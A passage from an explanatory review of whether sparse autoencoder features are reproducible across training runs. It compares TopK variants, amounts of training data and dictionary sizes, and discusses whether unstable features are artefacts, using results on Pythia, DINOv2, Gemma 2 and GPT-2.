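The last condition is weaker than the usual one because it only has to hold for combinations of features that occur. Researchers can also estimate it from data, whereas checking every possible set of features would take far too long.

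They then changed a TopK autoencoder in three steps. The first allows negative strengths and keeps the k values with the largest magnitude, so one dictionary entry can represent two opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the restricted isometry condition. The third replaces the simple encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. Each dictionary had 4,096 features, of which 40 were active. Once the dictionaries are matched, the overlap in the table is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

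| Version | Squared error, Pythia-160M | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features | Squared error, DINOv2 | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
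| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features, and 0.63 means they share about 31. Allowing negative strengths clearly increased the overlap on Pythia, while the penalty increased it only on DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the lowest overlap on both models, so lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more reproducible features.

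On synthetic data, all three changes together raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.997. That comparison disadvantages ordinary TopK because the synthetic features could be negative, but it shows that the method can work when the data come from a sparse linear dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute the failure of the five-step encoder on real models to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that real activations don't fit the assumed dictionary well enough. The theorem guarantees close agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the errors in the table are far from zero.

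### More data and larger dictionaries

More training data makes dictionaries more similar, even after the usual performance measures have almost stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
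|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even with 5 million tokens, pairing features by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK features, so the dictionaries were somewhat related. But most of those partners were not similar enough to count as the same feature. One pair with low-to-middling similarity matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

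These comparisons vary the amount of data rather than the random seed. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. The runs probably started from the same weights, so independent runs might agree less. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, two runs are certain to find the same features only if they have the same objective, enough data and successful optimisation, and if all of the objective's best solutions contain the same features. More data directly helps with only one of these conditions, so it may not be enough.

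Results on dictionary size are more favourable to the idea of stable features. Peng and colleagues argue that if activations come from a fixed list of features, a dictionary too small for the whole list should still recover the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. This assumes a suitable number of active features. They tested the prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes.

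Any two of the dictionaries from five collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For directions from principal component analysis, the share was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. Peng and colleagues also found that, in hierarchies such as those of places and species, the two largest dictionary sizes recovered both general and specific concepts best. Sometimes a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned in an even larger one. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries for language models, so the return of general features may depend on the model or the sparsity setting.

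This is the best evidence so far against the view that features always change with dictionary size, and it reopens the dispute over canonical units. But a substantial share of features, 30 per cent, lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and a vector for a whole text may have a simpler structure than activations inside a language model.

### Are unstable features artefacts?

If two runs produce different features, they can't both have found the complete list of features the model uses. The unmatched features may still be real, because a dictionary may be too small to hold all the model's features, and each run could then find a different part of the list.

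Some features must be much easier to find than others, because random selection from a single list doesn't fit the data. Paulo and Belrose observed that two runs on Pythia shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Random selection from a list of 78,000 would produce the same overlap, but it would leave only about 1 per cent of a run's features missing from all eight other runs. The actual figure was about 35 per cent. The features that appear only once must come from a far longer list, or from arbitrary choices made during training.

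Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions occupy fewer effective dimensions than stable ones, and that those from one run lie in nearly the same subspace as those from another. Each run seems to recover the same region of the activation space, but with different, arbitrary axes within it. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. With eight features active at a time, the autoencoders found the 80 features in nearly every run, but each of the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

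The uniqueness condition explains the difference. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so codes that use several of those 20 features aren't unique. In such a region, the data don't determine the directions of sparse features, just as they don't determine the axes of two Gaussian factors. An unstable feature may then be part of something real, but its direction, and any label based on that direction, depends on the random seed. The synthetic test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

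Agreement between runs is better evidence that a feature reflects the model than a convincing description is, though it also has limits. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted autoencoders to a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, even though many had convincing descriptions. Checking stability can therefore expose a failure that automated interpretability scores miss.

But the same error can appear in every run. The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible features in that comparison, but it also encourages absorption. If one run's feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short", another run's probably won't either. Finding such an error requires testing the feature against known examples or intervening in the model, because a second dictionary with the same bias would match the first.
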